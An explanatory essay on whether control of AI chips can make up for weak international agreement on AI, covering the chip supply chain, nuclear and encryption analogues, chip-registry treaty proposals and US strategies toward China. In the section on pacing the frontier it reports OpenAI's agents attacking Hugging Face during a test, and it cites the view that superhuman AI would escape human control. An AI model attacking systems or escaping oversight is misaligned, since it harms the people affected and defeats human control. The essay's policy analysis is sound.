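# Can control of AI chips make up for the other obstacles to governing AI?

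## How AI chips are made and what makes a technology governable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to govern because its software is easy to copy, its military value is high and states do not agree on its dangers. But the most advanced AI systems depend on specialised chips that only a few firms in a few countries can make. Can control of those chips make up for the other obstacles?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who has a copy can share it and still keep their own. Compute comes from hardware, often thousands of chips in a single data centre with a large supply of electricity.

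A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only a few firms or states can perform, which lets them deny it to everyone else. Its holders are the firms that do the work and the states with power over those firms. States mostly use that power through export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers. An AI chip passes through several chokepoints on its way to a data centre, and the holders change from one to the next.

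### The path of one chip

Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller of AI chips. An AI chip is a package of several parts, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes in a 2026 comparison of Nvidia with its Chinese rival Huawei. The logic die, a piece of silicon full of arithmetic units, does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and move it in and out fast enough to keep the logic die from sitting idle. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, on sale since late 2024, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory.

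Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies manufacture them. It has a large lead over other designers. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei each shipped between 132,000 and 226,000. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, measured by its peak rate of 8-bit operations. Analysts use the unit to add up chips with very different performance.

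Counts like these are estimates, since most of the companies do not publish unit sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing its revenue from AI hardware by the reported prices of its chip models. This gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed. An error of that size in the Voronoi count would shift Nvidia's share by only three or four percentage points.

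Nvidia's rivals also weaken control over AI chips less than their market share suggests, because their chips may well come from the same factories as Nvidia's. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, but buys them from the chip designer Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips.

A factory turns a finished chip design, which is a file, into silicon by projecting the pattern of each circuit layer onto a wafer, one layer after another. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and as of 2026 the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Factories without them can use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, and expose the same layer several times to draw finer features. Epoch AI notes that this makes production slower, more expensive and riskier.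 US export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese substitutes will probably not appear until after 2030.

TSMC buys the machines and runs the factories. It held 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), with Samsung at 5.9% and the Chinese firm SMIC at 5.4%. That market includes older processes and cheap parts for televisions, so it is a loose measure of leading-edge fabrication, the manufacture of chips on the most advanced processes. TSMC's share of AI chip production looks higher. TSMC makes Blackwell on its N4 process, and demand for Blackwell helped raise the company's share of the contract market to 72% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*.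 TSMC also makes Blackwell's successor, Rubin, on a process that fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre.

Still, TSMC has competitors at the frontier. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC did not expect its own until the third. The two devices, which are processors for laptops and phones, are good evidence that other firms can reach the most advanced process, but much weaker evidence that those firms could supply AI developers at scale. Advanced capacity is also scarce, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes part of the industry's record revenue to the continuing shortage.

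Newcomers struggle to make AI chips even when they have the machines, partly because of defects. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and one can ruin a die. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With an illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 67% of dies are good if each measures 4 square centimetres, but only about 43% are good at 8.5 square centimetres, which is close to the largest size manufacturers can make. AI chips need a great deal of silicon, so a factory with a less mature process, and therefore more defects, spends heavily on each usable chip. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the logic dies in its 2026 chip from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400.

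Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can change quickly, but no fourth supplier has appeared in the figures. The Chinese firm CXMT is worth watching because its share of ordinary memory chips, which are stacked to make HBM, rose from 4% to 10% over the same year. Epoch AI estimates that memory is currently the tightest constraint on Huawei's output of AI chips, which makes HBM as much of a chokepoint as the EUV machine.

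The last step is packaging, in which a manufacturer mounts the dies and the memory on the interposer. TSMC does this for Nvidia with a technique called CoWoS. Counterpoint Research names CoWoS among the sources of TSMC's 72% share, so the published figures for chipmaking already include some packaging but don't list it separately. Packaging is becoming more important because a lithography machine can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once, so designers who want a more powerful chip must put more dies side by side. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that area in 2026 and 14 times in 2028.

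Companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea thus hold most of the control over the whole production path. One of them, TSMC, both fabricates and packages chips, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims.

### What made earlier technologies governable

A concentrated supply chain gives regulators an unusual advantage. How much it helps depends on what else successful governance needs, which researchers usually study by looking at earlier technologies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It identifies three themes: lasting agreement on norms, the difference between physical and non-physical assets, and how governments and private companies share the work.

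Nuclear technology had the most favorable conditions for governance. Governments agreed that the danger was grave, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it concrete. Developing the technology was expensive. Secrets leaked and could not be taken back, but governments could monitor and restrict physical things: weapons tests, delivery systems and, above all, fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a weapon. Those who want to govern AI through chips have this precedent in mind. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

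The internet turned out well for nearly opposite reasons. It posed no obvious threat to human safety when it began, so loose governance was acceptable. The US government paid for the early research, bought early versions, and then handed the technology over to private bodies whose engineers shared a culture of open standards. Governments later found physical equipment that gave them some control, but they gave up control in other areas. For example, the engineers' main standards body once refused a US request to change internet protocols to give the authorities lawful access to communications.

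Encryption shows how controls on a technology can fail. At the end of the 1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) got academics to agree that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing research on codes. That agreement weakened as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption and felt excluded from decisions about it. The US government kept treating strong encryption as a munition and restricting its export. Then a critical report from the National Academies in 1996, new legislation and a series of court cases ended most of the controls within a few years. Determined users had obtained strong encryption anyway. American software firms had probably lost customers to foreign rivals, and the weakened products built for export left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023.

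Genetic engineering was easier to govern at first than it was later. In the early 1970s biologists voluntarily paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. Agreement on editing human embryos proved much harder, because the dispute was about ethics as well as safety and involved more people and more money. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, though his country's regulations prohibited such work.

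Vermeer scores the four technologies on the traits below. The AI column follows from what he writes about AI elsewhere in the study, and the genetic engineering column describes the field at the time of Asilomar.

| Trait | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but in dispute |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
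| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes, at the frontier |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not models |

Four cases prove little, and Vermeer picked these partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Still, they make it hard to believe that a physical asset is enough to make a technology governable. Work on human embryos involves physical subjects and strict law, yet governance failed once agreement weakened. Encryption suggests that even a determined government fails without a physical asset to control. A controllable object seems close to necessary for governing a dangerous technology, but not sufficient.

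Agreements between states are harder still, because no higher authority can enforce them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can prove claims about their conduct, treats arms control as a special case of regulation in which states mostly rely on reciprocity, meaning each complies as long as the others do. For reciprocity to work, the parties need a clear line between what the agreement forbids and what it permits, or they will quarrel over what counts as a breach. They also need enough transparency to see whether others are complying. Finally, compliance has to serve their interests, which becomes less likely as the military value of what is forbidden rises. Even the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which the report counts among the most successful, did not stop rogue regimes or terrorists.

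### How AI measures up

AI models are hard to govern by these standards. All the expensive machinery produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which a thief can copy like any other file. Some developers publish the weights on purpose, and anyone with enough hardware can then run these open-weight models. Vermeer expects governments that try to restrict such models to have the same trouble they had with encryption software.

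AI also has high military value. Armed forces see in it, as they saw in nuclear weapons, an advantage that an opponent may be unable to match. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI has so far been driven by commerce rather than the military, which makes it difficult to draw a clear line between forbidden and permitted work.

Agreement on the dangers of AI is weak. The biologists of the 1970s agreed about the risk even when they disagreed about the remedy, but Vermeer found no such agreement among AI researchers in 2024. Descriptions of an AI catastrophe were less detailed than descriptions of nuclear war had long been. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, the industry, including many of the signatories, ignored it.

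AI's reliance on hardware makes it easier to govern. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute that help. Large clusters of chips are detectable because of their size and electricity use. Chips are excludable because sellers can refuse to supply them. Officials can count chips and add up their processing power, and few firms make them. The table lists the high cost of entry at the frontier as a separate trait, but that is largely the cost of this hardware, so it should not count as an independent advantage. The cost would fall if better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

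Vermeer thinks a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organization that inspects nuclear sites, might work for AI if the risks are serious, the resources involved are substantial, the physical assets are controllable, and all parties agree on the need to reduce certain risks. Chips could be the controllable assets, but controlling them would not directly produce agreement. The dispute over chip control is mostly about whether that matters.

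### Three meanings of "compensate"

People who say that control of chips can compensate for weak agreement among states may mean different things. The offset, the degree to which control of chips makes up for the conditions for governance that AI lacks, could take the form of replacement, reduction or delay. To distinguish these with a rough notation, let N be the level of agreement among states that governing AI would ordinarily need, and A the level that exists, with A well below N.

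Replacement means that chips substitute for the missing condition, so that N falls to zero. The holders refuse to sell chips to a state that rejects their rules, and they no longer need its consent. This is the strongest claim, and it requires the refusal to hold against a rich and determined buyer for as long as the danger lasts. Even then, the holders must still agree with one another, and a monopoly on chips does not settle what limits they should accept on their own AI systems.

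Reduction is more modest. Governance still needs some agreement, but the requirement drops from N to some smaller n, and governance works if A is at least n. This could happen in two ways. If a handful of governments hold the supply, only they have to agree. And if states can count chips, they need less trust in each other's promises. Sastry and colleagues discuss two tools that would give states something to check. One is an international registry of AI chips. The other is hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or around a chip that report or limit where it is or what it computes.

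Delaying the spread of advanced AI doesn't reduce N, the level of agreement needed to govern it. Suppose control of chips slows the spread for T years, and agreement starts at A and grows by g a year. The attempt succeeds if A + gT reaches N. Success therefore depends on how fast agreement grows as well as how long the delay lasts, and even a long delay achieves nothing if nobody uses it to build agreement.

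Nobody can measure agreement on such a scale, but the notation makes it easier to notice a problem with delay, which is that g may be negative. American controls on encryption left lasting distrust of the NSA, and states subject to chip controls may also become less willing to negotiate. The same controls can shorten T, because they give buyers a reason to build their own supply chain and reward diversion, the redirection of lawfully sold chips to someone who isn't allowed to have them. They also don't reach the installed base, the chips that customers already own and use. A government could therefore enforce its controls well and gain several years, yet end up further from agreement than when it started.

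## The case that chips can be controlled like fissile material

Some researchers think governments can control AI chips much as they control the material for nuclear weapons. They accept that the comparison is rough, and they don't expect chip controls to replace agreement between states. They mostly propose a form of reduction, in which the few states that hold the supply agree on rules, then sell chips to everyone who follows them and to no one else.

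### Why chips are the thing to control

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating AI models once people are using them is not enough. Running a single copy of a trained model takes only a small number of chips, so regulators have little hope of finding every copy, and a criminal who has stolen one will ignore the rules. Also, if a model helps someone design a pathogen, the design is as easy to share as the model. Governments therefore have to regulate development as well, which means monitoring what goes into it.

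"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" rates compute high on four properties: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and made by a concentrated industry. No other input to AI rates high on all four. Data and algorithms are hard to detect, and nobody has a good measure of researchers' talent. The paper connects these properties to three things a government needs to be able to do: know who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influence who builds which systems and when (allocation), and respond when someone breaks a rule (enforcement).

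Detectability mainly helps governments see who could train a frontier model. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. Building one takes permits, a power supply and up to several billion dollars. Governments can therefore make a rough list of potential developers, even if those developers publish nothing. Satellite images are less useful for finding out what happens inside, because most large data centres run ordinary hardware and some could be underground.

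Compute can be measured, so a rule can set a clear threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns and how fast they are can also calculate, without reading any of its code, the largest training run it could have completed in a year, and rule out anything larger.

Allocation and enforcement depend more on excludability. A chip can't do one user's work while it is busy with another's, and whoever holds it can deny access to anyone else. Governments could use this to give cheap compute to defensive research, or to cut off a developer that breaks safety rules. Sastry and colleagues even discuss a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips and release them at the pace they thought society could absorb.

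Concentration in the chip industry makes these controls easier to enforce. Officials need records from only a few companies, and a rogue manufacturer could hardly build a secret factory for unregistered chips. The controls could also leave most computing alone, because AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022.

### The comparison with uranium

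An appendix to the same paper compares the two supply chains. Miners extract uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or, with further enrichment, weapons material. Chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models, some of which may be dangerously capable. Both routes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting for the material, tracking who produced it, where it went and how its owner used or disposed of it.

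Enrichment gets special attention because it determines a state's breakout time, the shortest time it would need to produce enough uranium for one weapon. A chip registry would allow a similar calculation. If a training run needs C operations, and a state has n chips that can each perform up to r operations a second, and training achieves a fraction u of that peak rate, the run takes C/(n × r × u) seconds. Doubling the number of chips halves the time, until the difficulty of connecting them reduces u.

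Sastry and colleagues concede that chips differ from fissile material in several ways. A chip does the processing, so it resembles a centrifuge more than uranium. That makes diversion worse in one respect, since a smuggled chip can help train one model after another. AI models also have far more legitimate uses than enriched uranium, so refusing to supply chips does everyone more harm. And because chips aren't radioactive, customs officers can't detect them at a port as they might detect nuclear material, and inspectors can't use the methods that identify a substance by its radiation.

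The most damaging difference between chips and fissile material is that stolen or published model weights let the recipient skip training, the step that chip controls cover. A stolen bomb design rarely gets a state very far, because the state still needs the fissile material. Sastry and colleagues respond that developers should protect their weights and that governments should act before dangerous ones are widely available. That is sensible advice, but it means that the uranium comparison supports controlling who can train a frontier model much better than it supports controlling who can use one.

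### The proposed bargains

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their nuclear export controls, keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

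Sastry and colleagues give the same range, but both works take it from a single 2019 source, so it counts as one piece of evidence. The comparison sets every nuclear item against only the most concentrated steps in chipmaking. This is reasonable because a buyer needs every step, so the one with the fewest manufacturers matters most, and there the contrast is six manufacturers against one. The count is a good guide to how many companies have to refuse a sale, but a poor guide to how long a state would take to build a substitute if they did.

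Belfield's main proposal for using this advantage is a Secure Chips Agreement, which he models on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article III of the NPT, parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards apply. Under Belfield's agreement, parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless a new International AI Agency had found it compliant. To comply, a state would have to regulate its frontier developers and track its chips. A state found noncompliant could regain access by changing its policies.

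He expects the agreement to grow in four steps out of the export controls that already exist:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Companies keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
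3. New chips carry hardware-enabled mechanisms, for example to confirm their location.
4. The parties withhold chips from states that stay outside the AI agency.

Only the last step makes access depend on how a state governs AI. The earlier steps improve controls that the United States and its allies want for other reasons. Belfield therefore thinks the path is politically realistic, though it might take decades.

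He gives two reasons why states would join. States that produce chips wouldn't want a "compute haven" training unsafe systems and undercutting their companies, just as they dislike tax havens. Other states would join to keep receiving chips. A stockpile wouldn't protect them for long, since new generations of chips overtake old ones within a few years. This is an advantage over uranium, which doesn't become obsolete. But it only applies to states that want to stay at the frontier, since a state that would settle for slightly older capabilities can keep using the chips it has.

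Belfield thinks the AI agency would probably consist of US allies, without China. He expects it to draw the same complaint as the NPT, that it divides the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not, and he names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers who might resent this. He replies that current controls already shut China out of advanced chips, so an agreement with conditions would at least give it a way to regain access.

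*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) offers outsiders more. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, especially with poorer states, and keeping high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members. An international body would set common standards, and its experts and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe notes that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, which makes the threat credible.

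A state might collect the benefits, such as chips, and then leave the scheme. O'Keefe says the benefits have to survive such a defection but doesn't settle how. Remote access to models and data centres would be safer for the other members than shipments of hardware, since they could switch it off, but the recipient would then depend on them permanently. He also thinks the scheme works best if private companies do most frontier development. A government may be willing to regulate its companies but much less willing to let foreigners inspect its own military projects.

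Belfield and O'Keefe are both lead authors on Sastry and colleagues' paper, so their proposals are better read as developments of its argument than as independent support for it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", but mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the superpowers to be restrained instead by the fear that a rival will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI.

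Hendrycks and colleagues propose layers of control that would reduce smuggling without ending it. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned resale. Officials would visit buyers, cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still in place, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed retired chips. Chips could also check their own location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.

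This version needs the least agreement. The United States and China can disagree about almost everything and still prefer that terrorists have no AI chips, just as the United States and Russia both preferred that Russian uranium stay locked up after the Soviet collapse. But it does not help resolve the dispute between the superpowers.

### A state outside the agreement

Suppose a rich state refuses to join something like the Secure Chips Agreement and wants to train a frontier model with 10^27 operations in 90 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves 30% of that peak. At that rate, the state would need about 430,000 H100s. Based on the power consumption they give for Nvidia's eight-chip servers, these would draw about 550 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips would reduce both figures,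 but the project would still be enormous.

The state could try to buy the chips openly, but Nvidia would need an export licence, the application would name the buyer, and the US government would refuse. Other designers would face the same rule. If the state tried to make its own chips, it couldn't buy EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory either.

The state could try to rent chips. A training run of this size takes more than 900 million chip-hours, and cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a provider that had to verify its large customers would notice. The provider could turn the customer away or stop the run partway through. The state might spread the work over several providers under false names, but then it would have to coordinate training between distant data centres, which is harder and less efficient.

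Smuggling is more promising. If a company in a member state registers 10,000 chips and secretly passes on 5% of them, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If it passes on only 1%, the chance falls to 63%. Even at 5% each, the state would need 860 such companies to collect its 430,000 chips. It would do better with a few dozen front companies that hand over all their chips and disappear. An audit would then discover the loss only after the chips had gone, and would help mainly by making the next front company harder to set up.

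If the state does get the chips, it has to house them, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily find an undeclared data centre. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, and they seem right to be, since a picture of a large building with a large power line doesn't prove that it holds AI chips. Even with good evidence, the members would need sanctions, sabotage or chips that they could disable remotely to stop the training run. Sastry and colleagues call remote disabling highly speculative. The members would also have to act before training ended, because the state would then have the model as a file that it could copy.

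The scheme is therefore strongest at the point of sale, where a few companies only have to refuse to sell, and it gets weaker with every step after that.

### What the argument assumes

The case depends on frontier AI continuing to need large numbers of scarce chips, which Belfield calls his key assumption. He thinks that by 2030 a frontier run could take 10^29 operations, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford. He says his proposals would make much less sense if extra compute stopped improving models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to train across many small sites. Sastry and colleagues accept that a given capability gets cheaper every year, but reply that the frontier keeps advancing, so the leaders will still need the most chips. This reply works better for competition between states than for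 terrorism, because someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only a good enough model, not the best one. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by describing nonproliferation as a way to gain time for society to become more resilient.

Leaks have to stay small, perhaps very small. By Voronoi's count, companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the 430,000 chips in the example are about 2.4% of a year's production. A control system that was 97% effective could therefore still let through enough chips for one frontier run, if a single buyer collected them all.

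Controlling chips works only if substitutes for them remain a long way off. Belfield wrote in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. But the controls themselves encourage the development of substitutes, and the more states the agreement excludes, the stronger this effect is.

Finally, the holders have to keep cooperating with one another. The existing controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States. O'Keefe expects the smaller partners to want formal procedures that restrain the more powerful ones, and American policy gives them reason to. At the end of its term, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted every country into three groups for access to chips. Within four months, the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

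## The case that the leverage is real but temporary

Other writers agree that control of chips gives the United States and its allies real power over who can build advanced AI, but they expect that power to fade as China learns to make good chips in large numbers. They see chip control as a delay and disagree about how governments should use the time.

The window, meaning how long the chokepoints will keep working, is separate from the lead, meaning how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. People usually estimate the window in years and the lead in months. The window can last a decade while the lead stays small, if Chinese developers find other ways to keep up.

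The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how long the leverage could last in *Why America Wins*. The group thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could delay this until the late 2030s.

The lead is harder to estimate. If the compute used in a frontier training run grows k-fold each year, and one country has R times as much compute as another, the second country can carry out a run of a given size about ln R / ln k years after the first. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts k at 4.2 since 2018. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 1.6 years, which fits the one to two years given in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI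 Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

The observed lead is smaller. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of the difference to distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that compute alone should put the top American developers about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation.

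### Keeping the lead

One strategy is to keep the lead until AI becomes powerful enough to settle the competition. The American developer Anthropic is a prominent advocate. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls more important. Three months later, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and would give the first nation to develop it a decisive strategic advantage.

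A temporary advantage might be enough because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A country that is ahead when this process speeds up may pull further ahead. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, well before China could supply itself with chips.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. To do so, it would have to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese developers' access to data centres abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and prevent distillation. Otherwise, Chinese models might be only a few months behind in 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in these controls.

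McGuire argues from the gap between American and Chinese hardware. In late 2025 the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the companies' published plans implied they would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He thinks compute is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage, and that China equals or surpasses it in talent, data and electricity. His production forecasts stop at 2027, so they are much stronger evidence of leverage now than of leverage in the 2030s.

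The opportunity for this strategy ends when China can make enough chips, or sooner if it can steal the models. Before then the United States has to build very capable AI, keep control of it, and turn it into an advantage that will outlast the chip monopoly. The last step gets the least attention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists that step among the unsolved problems of an American national AI project.

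If the leverage ends sooner than expected, or AI progresses more slowly, the strategy could backfire. The AI Futures Project concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. By then China would also have spent a decade under controls that give it a reason to build its own supply chain. A government that makes the opposite mistake, thinking it has three years when it has ten, will accept avoidable risks from hurried development.

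### Spending the lead

A country that is ahead can also use its lead to slow down. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He thought "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (making AI systems act as intended) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

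His plan has three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Chip controls give American companies room to slow down AI development. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts these companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He wants the US government to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent the theft of models. He believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

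If Chinese developers keep their current speed, every month by which American developers delay a given capability therefore shortens their lead by a month. Taking an extra year or two would use up all of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes the United States could secure by 2028, and far more than the seven-month lead that Epoch AI observes.

An American delay would probably shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk notes that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. Limits on American companies' compute or research methods would shorten the lead more, though according to ChinaTalk they would be unlikely to eliminate it. If, for illustration, any American delay held China back by half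 as long, a year's delay would reduce a seven-month lead to one month.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States should measure its lead over China in compute rather than months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. One leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On those figures, the American company could move about 70% of its research compute to safety work, security and serving customers and still match its rival. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own.

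This is a good argument for measuring compute, but it depends on how China divides its chips among companies. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools 10% of the world's AI compute in one project, while the largest American project has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. If research speed rises with compute as it does in Parrack's example, the American project would be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, which leaves much less room to slow down.

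The time available for pacing can therefore end while the chokepoints still work, because the American lead may run out first. Theft could end that lead suddenly. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models or the research behind them, and he doesn't think developers are on course to keep out a determined state. Developers would therefore need to secure their models early in the slowdown, then finish enough alignment work to justify speeding up again.

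The lead is easy to misjudge. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead. If governments overestimate the lead, Chinese developers could move ahead before the safety work is done, and American companies would probably abandon the slowdown quickly. If governments underestimate it, they give up safety work they had time to do.

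### Trading the leverage

A third strategy is to trade control of chips for an international agreement while China still wants the chips. Those who control the supply expect to lose that control anyway, so they try to get something lasting for it first. Under proposals like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, by contrast, they keep control and continue to set conditions.

Barnett and Scher describe an agreement that might be worth its drawbacks. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers were confident that they could proceed safely. The possible tools include controls on specialised chips. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under this plan and high under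 an American national project. These ratings are their own judgments, and they start from the belief that superhuman AI would escape human control by default.

How much the United States can get for lifting its chip controls depends on when it bargains. Suppose China loses c a year for lack of chips and expects to make its own in W years. It should then be willing to concede at most about c × W to end the controls. W shrinks every year, but c may grow as AI becomes more valuable, so the best time to bargain isn't necessarily the earliest. Once W is close to zero, though, lifting the controls would be worth almost nothing to China.

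The two governments may also disagree about how long the leverage will last. If Washington expects ten years and Beijing expects four, Washington may ask for more than twice what Beijing would concede. Both sides could bargain in good faith and still reach no agreement before China had its own chips.

A moratorium may also need to last longer than the leverage. Barnett and Scher think the necessary research could take decades, while even the AI Futures Project's longer estimate is that China will make its own chips by the late 2030s. The agreement would therefore have to open Chinese chip factories to inspection while China still wanted something in return. After that, it would depend on inspections and on each side's belief that continuing was in its interest.

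The United States would also have to decide how to deliver its side of the bargain. If it shipped millions of chips at once, it couldn't take them back if China broke the agreement. Shipping them in stages would be safer, as would the remote access to data centres that O'Keefe prefers. But China might not accept strict limits in return for something the United States could withdraw at any time.

### How the strategies conflict

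A government that intends to use its lead to win gives its rival little reason to sign an agreement. If the United States will keep the chips and set the rules whatever China does, China gains nothing by making concessions. But the United States can bargain with its lead only if it is willing to give it up, and it can no longer use any months of that lead it has spent on slower development to win or to bargain.

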